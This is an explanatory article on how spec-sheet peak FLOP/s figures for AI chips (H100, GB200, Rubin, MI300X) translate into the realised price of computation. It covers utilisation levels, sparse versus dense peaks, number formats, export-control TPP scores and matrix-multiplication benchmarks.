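# Theoretical and realised FLOPS in hardware price estimates: turning a spec-sheet peak into the real cost of computation

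## Peak performance, realised performance and the price of computation

The price of computation is the money needed to buy a given amount of arithmetic. In artificial intelligence (AI), that arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition on specialised chips. Analysts usually estimate the price from a chip's published cost and advertised speed. The advertised speed is a theoretical maximum, and chips running real models reach only part of it, often between a fifth and a half. Estimates based on the maximum therefore make computation look cheaper than it is.

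### Operations, rates and matrices

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the rate at which they are performed. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second, and one PFLOP/s is 10^15.

Writers often use "FLOPS" for both the speed of a chip and the number of operations in a calculation. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the A100 chip's speed as 312 TFLOPS, while NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* uses the same word for a number of operations. The distinction matters for prices because dollars per FLOP is the price of work done, while dollars per FLOP/s is the price of a machine that can work for years. To convert between them, an analyst has to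 know how many seconds the machine will be in service. A year has about 31.5 million seconds.

Nearly all the FLOP in a neural network come from matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a matrix of M rows and K columns by another of K rows and N columns, the chip pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. The result has M × N entries, and each entry takes K multiplications and K additions, so the total is 2 × M × N × K FLOP. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP, which a chip running at 1 PFLOP/s would complete in roughly a thousandth of a second.

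A typical layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix of learned weights by a matrix of inputs. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in one layer of the language model BERT running on NVIDIA's V100 chip, matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the FLOP but only 61% of the running time. The remaining time went to steps such as normalisation, which involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data to and from memory. Chips and software have changed since 2020, so the 61% figure is out of date, but a chip in constant use can still spend much of its time on steps that contribute few FLOP.

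Network designers have a good reason to favour matrix multiplication: bigger matrices give a chip more arithmetic to do for every byte it fetches. Engineers call this ratio of FLOP to bytes the arithmetic intensity. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, points out that doubling the sides of two square matrices increases the data fourfold and the operations eightfold.

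### Chips and number formats

Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many identical processors that work in parallel (the A100 has 108) and share a stack of fast memory. NVIDIA, the dominant vendor, equips each processor in its data-centre GPUs with matrix units called Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA engineers, reports that one processor in the company's H100 can perform 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers in its matrix units, against 256 on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose units. An AI chip's headline speed is the speed of its matrix units, and its other arithmetic is far slower. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is more specialised still. *How to Think About TPUs* describes it as basically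 a core for matrix multiplication with fast memory attached.

Speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number (32 in FP32, 16 in BF16, eight in FP8). Fewer bits mean less precision and usually a higher peak. NVIDIA lists one Rubin-generation GPU at 0.13 PFLOP/s in FP32, 4 in BF16, 17.5 in FP8 and 35 in NVFP4, its own four-bit format. It also lists a "sparse" NVFP4 figure of 50 PFLOP/s, which counts multiplications the chip skips because some of the values are zero. The chip's price is the same in every format, so dividing it by 50 PFLOP/s understates the cost of training a model in BF16 by a factor of 12.5, before any of the losses described below.

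### The price formula

The relation at the centre of the subject is short:

price per realised FLOP = hourly cost ÷ (peak FLOP/s × 3,600 × utilisation)

The hourly cost of a chip is its rental price or, for an owner, the total cost of ownership, which includes purchase, server, network, building, power, financing and upkeep, spread over the hours of service. Peak FLOP/s times 3,600 is the number of operations the chip would perform in an hour at its theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum that becomes useful work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines it as empirical performance divided by peak performance. *I paid for the whole GPU* (2025), from the cloud provider Modal, defines it as output achieved divided by capacity paid for.

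An estimate that omits utilisation implicitly assumes it is 100%. Real utilisation is lower, so the estimate always overstates throughput and understates cost. The true price of computation is twice the peak-based price at 50% utilisation and four times at 25%. Because price is inversely proportional to utilisation, an error of ten percentage points matters more when utilisation is low. The price rises by a quarter if utilisation is 40% instead of an assumed 50%, but doubles if it is 10% instead of an assumed 20%.

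### Four levels of performance

Much of the confusion in published estimates comes from mixing up four speeds: the advertised peak, the rate a chip sustains on matrix multiplication, the rate it achieves during a run, and the rate an owner gets from a whole fleet over time. A hypothetical chip with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 and a price of $3.60 an hour helps to distinguish them.

The vendor calculates the advertised peak by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each performs per clock cycle and by the highest clock frequency. For the H100 in BF16, this gives 989 TFLOP/s. The hypothetical chip would perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at its peak, so at $3.60 an hour, 10^18 FLOP would cost $1.

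**Sustained matrix-multiplication rate.** Large matrix multiplications run back to back draw so much power that the chip slows its clock to stay within its limits. When Pedersen and colleagues ran one on an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 MHz, compared with the 1,830 MHz assumed in the advertised peak. That difference alone limits the chip to about 74% of its peak, which fits Modal's rule of thumb that raw matrix multiplication reaches 70–80%. If the invented chip sustains 800 TFLOP/s, the price of its computation rises to $1.25.

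**Utilisation during a run.** Training a model also involves moving data, exchanging results between chips and waiting for the slowest of them. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the FLOP/s that the model's mathematics requires at the observed speed, divided by the hardware's peak. Modal cites 38–41% for Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. MFU can be much lower in ordinary jobs. Pedersen and colleagues found a mean of 25.1%, with a standard deviation of almost 11 percentage points, across 608 training jobs that one research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. At 40% MFU, the invented chip delivers 400 TFLOP/s and the price is $2.50.

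MFU's denominator is the advertised peak, so MFU already includes the loss from the slower clock. Multiplying the 40% MFU by the 80% sustained rate would count that loss twice.

**Fleet utilisation.** An owner pays for every hour, including hours when chips are idle, broken or repeating work lost in a crash. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's TPU fleet, starts from the fleet's total capacity in chip-hours and splits efficiency into three factors, which cover scheduling (whether all the chips a job needs are available at the same time), how the job runs once it has them, and how efficient the program itself is. If the hypothetical chip does useful work at 40% of its peak for only half the hours its owner pays for, fleet utilisation is 20% and the price rises to $5.

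| Level | Useful rate (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Price of 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak | 1,000 | 100% | $1.00 |
| Sustained matrix multiplication | 800 | 80% | $1.25 |
| During a training run | 400 | 40% | $2.50 |
| Fleet, over all paid hours | 200 | 20% | $5.00 |

On this chip, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $1 million at the spec-sheet peak, $2.5 million at the throughput achieved during the run, and $5 million if its share of the fleet's lost hours is included.

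Assuming that chips are in use for half the paid hours seems plausible, though good public figures on idle time are scarce. Modal cites a 2024 industry survey in which most organisations had less than 70% of their GPUs running application code even at peak demand. Modal sells a remedy for this problem, so the figure calls for some caution. In a review of several large internal clusters at NVIDIA, Pedersen and colleagues found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% that they describe as healthy. However, only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU. The average also excludes time when chips stood idle, which would lower utilisation over all paid hours.

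Which level of utilisation applies depends on who pays for idle hours. A customer who rents chips for a single run should use that run's utilisation, adjusted for any hours lost to failures and restarts, because the rent already covers the time when the owner had no customer. An owner who starts from the total cost of ownership per hour bears the cost of idle hours directly, and so needs the fleet figure.

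The "GPU utilisation" that common monitoring tools display is different from all of these levels. It measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program, however little arithmetic the program did, so it does not belong in the price formula. Modal gives the example of a job that has deadlocked during a communication step, where the monitor shows full utilisation even though the job makes no progress. CoreWeave, another cloud provider, also warns its customers that a high reading does not mean a training run is efficient.

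### Who needs the conversion

Forecasters of AI progress need the realised price of computation because they project how much computation future budgets will buy. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, but it uses spec-sheet peaks and cautions that realised performance per dollar can differ substantially. Correcting for utilisation would change the level of the series but not its growth rate if utilisation stayed constant from one chip generation to the next, whereas it would change the growth rate too if utilisation drifted.

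Some people use the formula directly to estimate what a model cost to train. Others run it backwards to estimate how much computation went into a model whose developer has not published the figure. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compiled in connection with the EU AI Act, describes two methods for this, one based on hardware and one that starts from the model's parameters. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak performance and utilisation. Leaving out utilisation has the opposite effect here, making the training run look larger than it was.

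Buyers choose between chips that differ in both peak performance and price. Patel and Nishball (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared NVIDIA's H100 with the newer GB200 system by MFU, total cost of ownership and the cost of training on a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and judged the comparison less simple than NVIDIA's marketing suggests. Efficiency also matters to companies that already own their chips. Pedersen and colleagues note that undetected inefficiency can double the effective cost of computation.

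### Why "realised" has no single value

No single correction factor converts a chip's peak into its realised performance, because the same chip achieves different fractions of its peak on different work. NVIDIA's guide to GPU performance gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs on the V100. With a batch of 512 examples, the layer performs 315 FLOP for every byte it moves, and the arithmetic units limit its speed. With one example at a time, it performs about 1 FLOP per byte. The V100's main memory supplies roughly 900 gigabytes a second, so the chip cannot exceed about 0.9 TFLOP/s at that intensity, less than 1% of its 125 TFLOP/s peak.

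The gap between peak and realised performance also depends on the number format. In training tests on its B200 chip, NVIDIA measured 1,165 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16 and 1,850 in NVFP4, with a few layers left in BF16 to keep the training stable. At the same hourly cost, this 1.59-fold increase lowers the price per FLOP by 37%. The peak figures would imply a 75% reduction, since the NVFP4 peak is four times the BF16 peak on the GB200, which belongs to the same Blackwell generation.

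Utilisation can change even when the price of computation does not. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200 chips that normally mixed four-, eight- and 16-bit formats but sometimes switched to BF16 alone for debugging. The chips delivered about the same FLOP/s in both modes, but MFU rose in the BF16 periods because it was calculated against a lower peak. A utilisation figure is therefore valid only with the peak used to calculate it. An analyst who takes the percentage from one source and the peak from another can be wrong by a factor of two or four, with nothing in the arithmetic to reveal the error.

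## Working out what a vendor's peak figure means

An advertised peak is calculated, so anyone who knows the inputs can repeat the calculation. This is worth doing because a spec sheet lists many peaks. NVIDIA's table for the H100 lists peaks from 30 to 3,958 TFLOP/s, and only one or two of them suit any given price calculation.

### Rebuilding the peak from its parts

Pedersen and colleagues use the following formula:

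peak FLOP/s = number of processors × FLOP per cycle per processor × maximum clock frequency

The fastest version of the H100 has 132 processors. Each contains four Tensor Cores, and each Tensor Core completes 512 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. A multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so one processor performs 4 × 512 × 2 = 4,096 FLOP per cycle. At the Tensor Cores' maximum clock of 1,830 MHz, the peak is

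132 × 4,096 × 1,830 × 10^6 = 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s.

Each GPU in the newer GB200 has 148 processors, which perform 8,192 FLOP per cycle at up to 2,062 MHz:

148 × 8,192 × 2,062 × 10^6 = 2,500 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 2,500 TFLOP/s.

Both results match NVIDIA's published figures. Most of the 2.5-fold gain came from doubling the work done per cycle, while the extra processors and the faster clock each added 12–13%.

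The clock is the easiest input to get wrong. Most of the H100 can run at 1,980 MHz, but putting that number into the formula gives 1,070 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, report a lower maximum clock speed for the matrix units without giving a reason. The most likely reason is power, since these units perform 16 times as many FLOP per cycle as the general-purpose units. The matrix units may run at the full 1,980 MHz on 64-bit numbers, where they complete far fewer operations per cycle, which would fit this explanation. For the GB200, they found no public figure for a separate matrix clock, so they used the general one.

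### Dense or sparse

NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and FP16, with an asterisk. This is twice the figure derived above. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's page about the chip, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values without sparsity are half as large.

The sparsity is a fixed pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four consecutive values in a matrix must be zero. The matrix units skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. NVIDIA still counts the skipped operations, so the advertised rate doubles. Its data-centre GPUs have had this feature since the A100 in 2020. A model has the pattern only if its developers prune it by setting half the weights to zero in the right places, which can reduce accuracy. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so its price should be calculated from the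 dense peak.

Using the sparse figure by mistake halves the computed price of an H100's work. *FastGRPO* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a paper on faster training of reasoning models, makes this mistake in an appendix that compares chips. It lists the A100 at its dense 312 TFLOP/s and the H100 at its sparse 1,979, so the H100 appears 6.3 times as fast when the true ratio is 3.2. It also lists NVIDIA's B100 at a sparse 3,500 and the faster B200 at a dense 2,250. If the two chips cost the same, the B100 would seem 36% cheaper per FLOP, although on dense figures it is 29% more expensive. These errors could distort a price comparison based on the table, but they do not affect the paper's own method, because Zhang and colleagues measure the point at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck instead of relying on the appendix.

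Reference data can also mix sparse and dense peaks. The Lincoln AI Computing Survey's *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*, from MIT, lists 16-bit peaks of 1,000 TFLOP/s for the H100 SXM and between 1,670 and 1,980 TFLOP/s for versions of the H200. The H200 has larger and faster memory than the H100 but does arithmetic no faster, so the apparent gain comes from comparing sparse figures with a dense one.

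### Which number format

Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak. The H100's dense peak is 494.5 TFLOP/s in TF32 (a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them at reduced precision), 989 in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. A peak figure alone does not identify the format, because the dense FP8 peak equals the sparse BF16 peak, and the dense BF16 peak equals the sparse TF32 peak. The one petaflop in TF32 that NVIDIA's H100 page advertises "with zero code changes" is the sparse rate, so an unpruned model could reach at most half of it.

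The doubling rule, which analysts often use to fill gaps in a spec sheet, fails on recent chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the B300 (Blackwell Ultra) performs 14,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 and 4,500 in FP8, a ratio of 3.1. Rubin's dense NVFP4 peak is twice its FP8 peak, but its FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak. An analyst who halved the NVFP4 figure twice would get 8.75 PFLOP/s in BF16 instead of the 4 that NVIDIA lists, and would compute a price per FLOP/s that is 54% too low.

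Narrower number formats fall short of their theoretical gains even in pure matrix multiplication. On large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues found that the GB200 ran 1.78 times as fast in BF16 as in TF32, 3.27 times as fast in FP8 and 6.10 times as fast in NVFP4, compared with theoretical multiples of two, four and eight. Part of the shortfall comes from scaling factors, extra numbers that the chip must process along with each block of eight- or four-bit values.

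Mixing formats also distorts comparisons over time. The thousandfold gain in eight years cited for "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, comes from comparing the 2016 P100's 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 with the B200's 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4. Removing a factor of two for sparsity and four for the narrower format leaves a gain of about 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues also object to using the law as a forecast, because the number of bits cannot keep falling.

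### Matrix units or general-purpose units

The H100's general-purpose units peak at 67 TFLOP/s in FP32, which follows from the same formula with 256 FLOP per cycle and the full 1,980 MHz clock. This is the right peak for some scientific software, but it is about a fifteenth of the dense BF16 rate that matters for neural networks.

Spec tables sometimes mix figures for the two kinds of unit. In a row labelled "FP32 Compute", Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 67 TFLOP/s for the full-power H100 and 800 for the slower PCIe card, which makes the PCIe card look about 12 times as fast. The 800 corresponds to an early sparse TF32 figure for the PCIe card's matrix units.

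This confusion can make a price estimate too high. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise a price series by the economist Martin Baily and co-authors for using FP32 rates that leave out matrix units. For an H100, that choice makes a FLOP look almost 15 times as expensive as it does at the dense BF16 peak. It also understates the growth rate, since most of the recent improvement in GPUs has been in the matrix units.

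### Which version, and how many chips

"H100" is the name of several products. The SXM version is a module for purpose-built servers and draws up to 700 watts. The PCIe version is a card for standard slots and is limited to 300–350 watts. It has only 114 working processors, according to an early NVIDIA white paper. The card's dense 16-bit peak is 756.5 TFLOP/s, which implies a matrix clock of about 1,620 MHz. Dividing the price of a PCIe card by the SXM peak makes its computation look 24% cheaper than it is. A third version, the NVL, has a dense peak of about 835 TFLOP/s.

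NVIDIA's Max-Q cards, which run at a lower power limit than the standard model, need the same care. Operators can also lower an H100's power limit themselves, which may slow the chip but doesn't change its spec-sheet peak.

Early figures can also be wrong. The white paper gave provisional dense peaks of 1,000 TFLOP/s for the SXM version and 800 for the PCIe card, and warned that the final products might differ. The Lincoln AI Computing Survey still lists 800 for the PCIe card, which is about 6% too high.

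The final check is how many chips the figure covers. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet (2023) gave the NVL's specifications for two cards joined by a bridge. Its 16-bit figure of 3,958 TFLOP/s is for the pair and assumes sparsity, but Zhang and colleagues entered it as the peak of the H100 NVL. The current product page lists 1,671 TFLOP/s with sparsity for a single card. Dividing the price of one card by 3,958 would give about a fifth of the correct price per dense FLOP.

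NVIDIA lists Rubin's sparse NVFP4 rate as 50 PFLOP/s for one GPU, 100 for a "superchip" with two GPUs and 3,600 for a rack with 72. Each GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and NVIDIA once planned to count those pieces and call the rack NVL144. Dividing the rack's performance by 144 gives the rate for half a GPU, which should not be compared with the price of a whole one.

The table shows how much an analyst would misestimate the price of computation on an H100 SXM by mistaking various published or derived figures for its dense 16-bit peak.

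| Figure used (TFLOP/s) | What it describes | Computed price ÷ correct price |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | FP32 on general-purpose units | 14.8 |
| 494.5 | Dense TF32 | 2.0 |
| 756.5 | Dense 16-bit, PCIe card | 1.31 |
| 989 | Dense 16-bit, SXM | 1.00 |
| 1,070 | Dense 16-bit at the wrong clock | 0.92 |
| 1,979 | Sparse 16-bit, or dense FP8 | 0.50 |
| 3,958 | Sparse FP8, or sparse 16-bit for two NVL cards | 0.25 |

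### Headline figures for current chips

NVIDIA has changed how it labels sparsity. On the H100 page, every matrix figure from TF32 downwards is sparse, so each must be halved to get the dense figure. On the Rubin page, only the largest figure, "NVFP4 Inference", is sparse. The figures for "NVFP4 Training", FP8, BF16 and TF32 are already dense, so halving them would be wrong. Halving would also be wrong for the sparse figure, because 50 PFLOP/s is only 1.43 times the dense NVFP4 figure of 35 PFLOP/s.

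This labelling affects comparisons between generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that a Rubin GPU offers five times the inference performance of Blackwell and 3.5 times the training performance. Both ratios imply 10 PFLOP/s for Blackwell, which is its dense NVFP4 peak, so the fivefold figure compares Rubin's sparse peak with Blackwell's dense peak. In BF16, the gain is 1.6-fold, from 2.5 PFLOP/s for a GB200 GPU to 4 PFLOP/s for Rubin. A buyer who trains in BF16 would therefore pay more per peak FLOP on Rubin if it cost over 1.6 times as much as a GB200 GPU.

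For other vendors' chips, a second source can show whether a peak figure is dense or sparse. The Lincoln AI Computing Survey lists AMD's MI355X at 5,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who leave sparsity out, put the chip's 16-bit peak at 1.12 times the B300's, or roughly 2,500, so the survey's figure, at twice that, appears to be sparse. The survey also lists a dense 2,310 TFLOP/s for Google's Ironwood TPU and a sparse 4,500 for NVIDIA's B200. The B200's dense peak is 2,250, slightly below Ironwood's, although the listed figures make it look almost twice as fast. The survey covers only the first generation of Amazon's Trainium, at 190 TFLOP/s, so that figure can't be used to estimate the price of computation on later generations.

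Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI chips comes mainly from vendors' datasheets. Comparisons between those chips should use the same number format throughout.

### Total Processing Performance

Export rules need a single number for each chip. The United States uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues set out as follows:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions × bits per number

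A multiply-accumulate counts as two FLOP, so TPP is the peak in TFLOP/s times the number of bits in the number format. The calculation uses only dense rates. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 2,368 |
| A100 | 312 | 624 (integers) | 1,248 (integers) | 4,992 |
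| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 14,000 | 56,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 |

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted exports to China of chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 only just met both criteria. Under the January 2025 version, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself, and lower thresholds applied to chips with a high TPP relative to their silicon area. One of those thresholds was 2,400, slightly above the TPP of the H20, which NVIDIA designed mainly for export.

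Under TPP, an operation's value is proportional to its number of bits, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations or four 4-bit ones. When halving the bits doubles the speed, the score doesn't depend on the format, so the H100 scores practically the same in BF16 and FP8. The B300 would score 36,000 in FP8, but its unusually fast FP4 mode raises its official score to 56,000.

The choice of performance measure also affects price comparisons. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offers 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar as the H200, the best NVIDIA chip that US policy allowed approved foreign customers to buy after December 2025. At the same prices, the B300 offers only about 1.65 times as much dense FP8 performance per dollar.

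TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but the actual value of the 4-bit operation depends on the model. If a model works equally well in both formats, the 4-bit operation does the same job and TPP undervalues it fourfold. If the work requires 16 bits, the chip's 4-bit speed is no use. Rubin's TPP is 8.8 times the H100's, but its BF16 peak is only four times as high. Regulators have some reason to accept this imprecision, since they cannot know what a buyer will run. Someone costing a particular workload usually knows what will run, and should use the dense peak in that workload's format.

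## Measuring what a chip sustains on matrix multiplication

Engineers measure a chip's sustained rate by timing repeated multiplications of two large matrices. The result is an upper bound on the chip's rate in training, where memory traffic and communication take up some of the time. It also makes chips from different vendors easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on the clock frequency each vendor chose for its advertised peak.

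### The controlled test

*FP8 GEMM Optimization on AMD CDNA4 Architecture*, an article from AMD, calculates the rate as

FLOP/s = 2 × M × N × K ÷ t

where M, N and K are the dimensions of the matrices and t is the time in seconds. A chip that multiplies two square matrices with 8,192 rows in 1.53 milliseconds runs at about 720 TFLOP/s. The time depends on how the engineer sets up the test, and several common shortcuts make it too short.

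Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) describe a careful version of this measurement in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. They spent five months testing NVIDIA's H100 and H200 against the MI300X, AMD's rival chip from late 2023. Four of their five matrix shapes came from Meta's training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the fifth was the customary 8,192 by 8,192 square. The multiplications ranged from about 0.27 trillion to 1.9 trillion FLOP. Some shapes suit a chip much better than others, so an engineer who can choose the shape can raise the result without changing the chip.

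They timed the multiplications with do_bench, a function from OpenAI, using a warm-up setting of 30 and a repetition setting of 200. Both settings are in milliseconds, so an H100 has time to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices about 130 times. The warm-up keeps one-off work, such as loading the program, out of the result and brings the chip up to its full power draw. After being idle, a chip can briefly run at a higher clock speed than it can sustain, and a test of only a few repetitions may measure that temporary speed.

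Between repetitions, do_bench clears the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Otherwise parts of the matrices would still be there from the previous repetition, and the chip would skip some of the reads from main memory that running a real model requires. This would probably help the MI300X more than the H100, because the MI300X's largest cache holds 256 MB and the H100's holds 50 MB, while an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in BF16 takes up 134 MB.

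Speed also varies between repetitions, so the fastest one overstates what the chip can sustain. Patel and colleagues took the median and recommend a mean or median over at least 100 repetitions. They criticise a popular benchmark, which had put the MI300X close to the H100, for reporting the maximum and not clearing the cache.

The last choice is what numbers to put in the matrices. They affect the speed because they affect how much power the chip draws. Patel and colleagues drew them at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which they consider closest to the values in a modern neural network.

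### Results by chip

In BF16, the H100 and H200 reached about 720 TFLOP/s, or 73% of their peak. The MI300X reached about 620 TFLOP/s, or 47% of its much higher peak of 1,307. In FP8, the NVIDIA chips reached about 1,280 TFLOP/s out of 1,979 (65%), and the MI300X reached about 990 out of 2,615 (38%).

These results reverse the price comparison between the two vendors. If an H100 and an MI300X cost the same per hour, computation on the MI300X is 24% cheaper at the peak BF16 rates but 16% more expensive at the measured rates. The MI300X would have to cost about 14% less per hour to match the H100's measured cost of computation.

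The test measured AMD's software as well as its chip. The MI300X figures came from a custom software build that an AMD engineer made for the test, and AMD's public release was slower. For a couple of months in 2024, two equivalent commands in PyTorch, the most common framework for training, ran the same multiplication at different speeds on AMD chips because one called an older library. Patel and colleagues reported the bug and AMD fixed it. The 47% is therefore the MI300X's result with December 2024 software, and better software could raise it.

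Writers still use the figure without that qualification. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, an August 2026 survey, repeats the 620 TFLOP/s and attributes it to AMD's immature libraries and communication software. The libraries may well be part of the explanation, but communication between chips cannot slow a test that runs on one chip.

Newer evidence comes from the MI300A, a chip of the same generation that combines a GPU with a CPU. It has 228 GPU processors, against the MI300X's 304, so its peaks are about 981 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 1,961 in FP8. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports measured maxima of 565 and 1,080 TFLOP/s, or 58% and 55% of peak. The increase in FP8, from 38% to 55%, suggests that AMD's software has improved since 2024. But the later figures are maxima, and the MI300A has a different power budget, so software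 may not account for all of the increase.

A year after the first test, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) gave higher ranges in *TPUv7*: about 80% of peak for Hopper (the H100's generation), 70-something% for Blackwell, and the 50s to 60s in percent for AMD's MI300 series. Their tests were designed to maximise throughput and used matrix shapes far from those in real workloads.

Chillee's script *H100 peak matmul FLOPS* shows how such a result comes about. It reached 780 TFLOP/s, or 79% of peak, using normally distributed inputs and ten seconds of repetitions. The script tests several versions of the multiplication program and keeps the fastest, and a comment in the code recommends a setting that shifts power from the cache to the matrix units. Chillee also seems to have chosen the matrix shape deliberately. A GPU divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns them to its processors.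 With tiles of 128 by 256, Chillee's output of 4,224 by 2,048 makes 264 tiles, exactly two for each of the H100's 132 processors. The 8,192 square makes 2,048 tiles, or about 15.5 per processor, so some processors are idle in the last round.

For an H100, 73% of peak is a reasonable figure for matrix shapes from real training, and 80% is close to the best case. Using one figure instead of the other changes the price per FLOP by less than a tenth.

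The evidence on Blackwell is less settled. Pedersen and colleagues ran FP16 multiplications on a GB200 for 50 minutes, and the chip's hardware counters showed about 55% of peak, or roughly 1,375 TFLOP/s. They were studying errors in clock readings rather than trying to reach the highest rate, and they don't explain why the figure is so far below 70%. Heat may have built up over the longer test, or the server may have had a tighter power limit. The true figure is unlikely to be much lower than 55%, since NVIDIA's BF16 training test on the similar B200 reached 52% of that chip's peak even with the overheads of training. Computation costs 36% more if a chip sustains 55% of its peak than if it sustains 75%, so an estimate for Blackwell should allow for both.

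| Chip and format | Sustained rate (TFLOP/s) | Share of dense peak | Source and type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 720 | 73% | Patel and colleagues, mostly training shapes, 2024 |
| H100, BF16 | 780 | 79% | Chillee, favourable shape and settings |
| H100, FP8 | 1,280 | 65% | Patel and colleagues, 2024 |
| GB200, FP16 | about 1,375 | about 55% | Pedersen and colleagues, 50 minutes, hardware counters |
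| MI300X, BF16 | 620 | 47% | Patel and colleagues, custom AMD software, 2024 |
| MI300X, FP8 | 990 | 38% | Patel and colleagues, custom AMD software, 2024 |
| MI300A, FP16 | 565 | 58% | *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, measured maximum |
| MI300A, FP8 | 1,080 | 55% | *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, measured maximum |

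### Power limits and the clock

Chips fall short of their peak mainly because power and temperature limits keep them below the clock frequency used in the peak formula. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA and AMD both use the highest frequency the chip can reach, even if only intermittently. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, a documentation page for its profiling tool, warns that some of its theoretical maxima assume the maximum clock and may be unrealistic for some workloads.

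A standard approximation for the power that a chip spends on switching its transistors is

power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where activity is the share of transistors that switch in each cycle, and capacitance is a property of the circuit. Higher frequencies generally need a higher voltage, so power rises much faster than speed. If voltage had to rise in proportion to frequency, the H100 that averaged 1,352 MHz in the test by Pedersen and colleagues would have needed about 2.5 times as much power to hold the 1,830 MHz in its peak formula. Real chips depart from this simple rule, but it explains why vendors can't close the gap with a slightly larger power supply.

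In that test the chip multiplied 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in BF16 while Pedersen and colleagues sampled its clock a thousand times a second. The clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz. At the average clock, the chip would deliver 731 TFLOP/s if its matrix units were constantly supplied with data. The 720 TFLOP/s measured in 2024 is 98% of that. The two tests used different machines, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the clock accounts for nearly all of the H100's shortfall.

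By the same calculation, the MI300X's 620 TFLOP/s would correspond to fully occupied matrix units running at just under 1,000 MHz, compared with the chip's maximum of 2,100 MHz. Either the clock fell by more than half or the matrix units were often idle. In *Posts by Ben Sander*, on AMD's developer blog, Sander lists both frequency management and software efficiency as influences on the sustained rate.

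Power also explains why a test with matrices full of zeros overstates a chip's speed on real data. Every product is zero, so few transistors switch from one operation to the next. The chip therefore draws less power and can keep its clock higher, completing the same number of operations in less time. On the H100 that Pedersen and colleagues tested, such inputs could raise the result by at most 35%, which is the gain from running at 1,830 MHz instead of 1,352 MHz. This effect is different from the sparse peak, where the chip skips some multiplications altogether.

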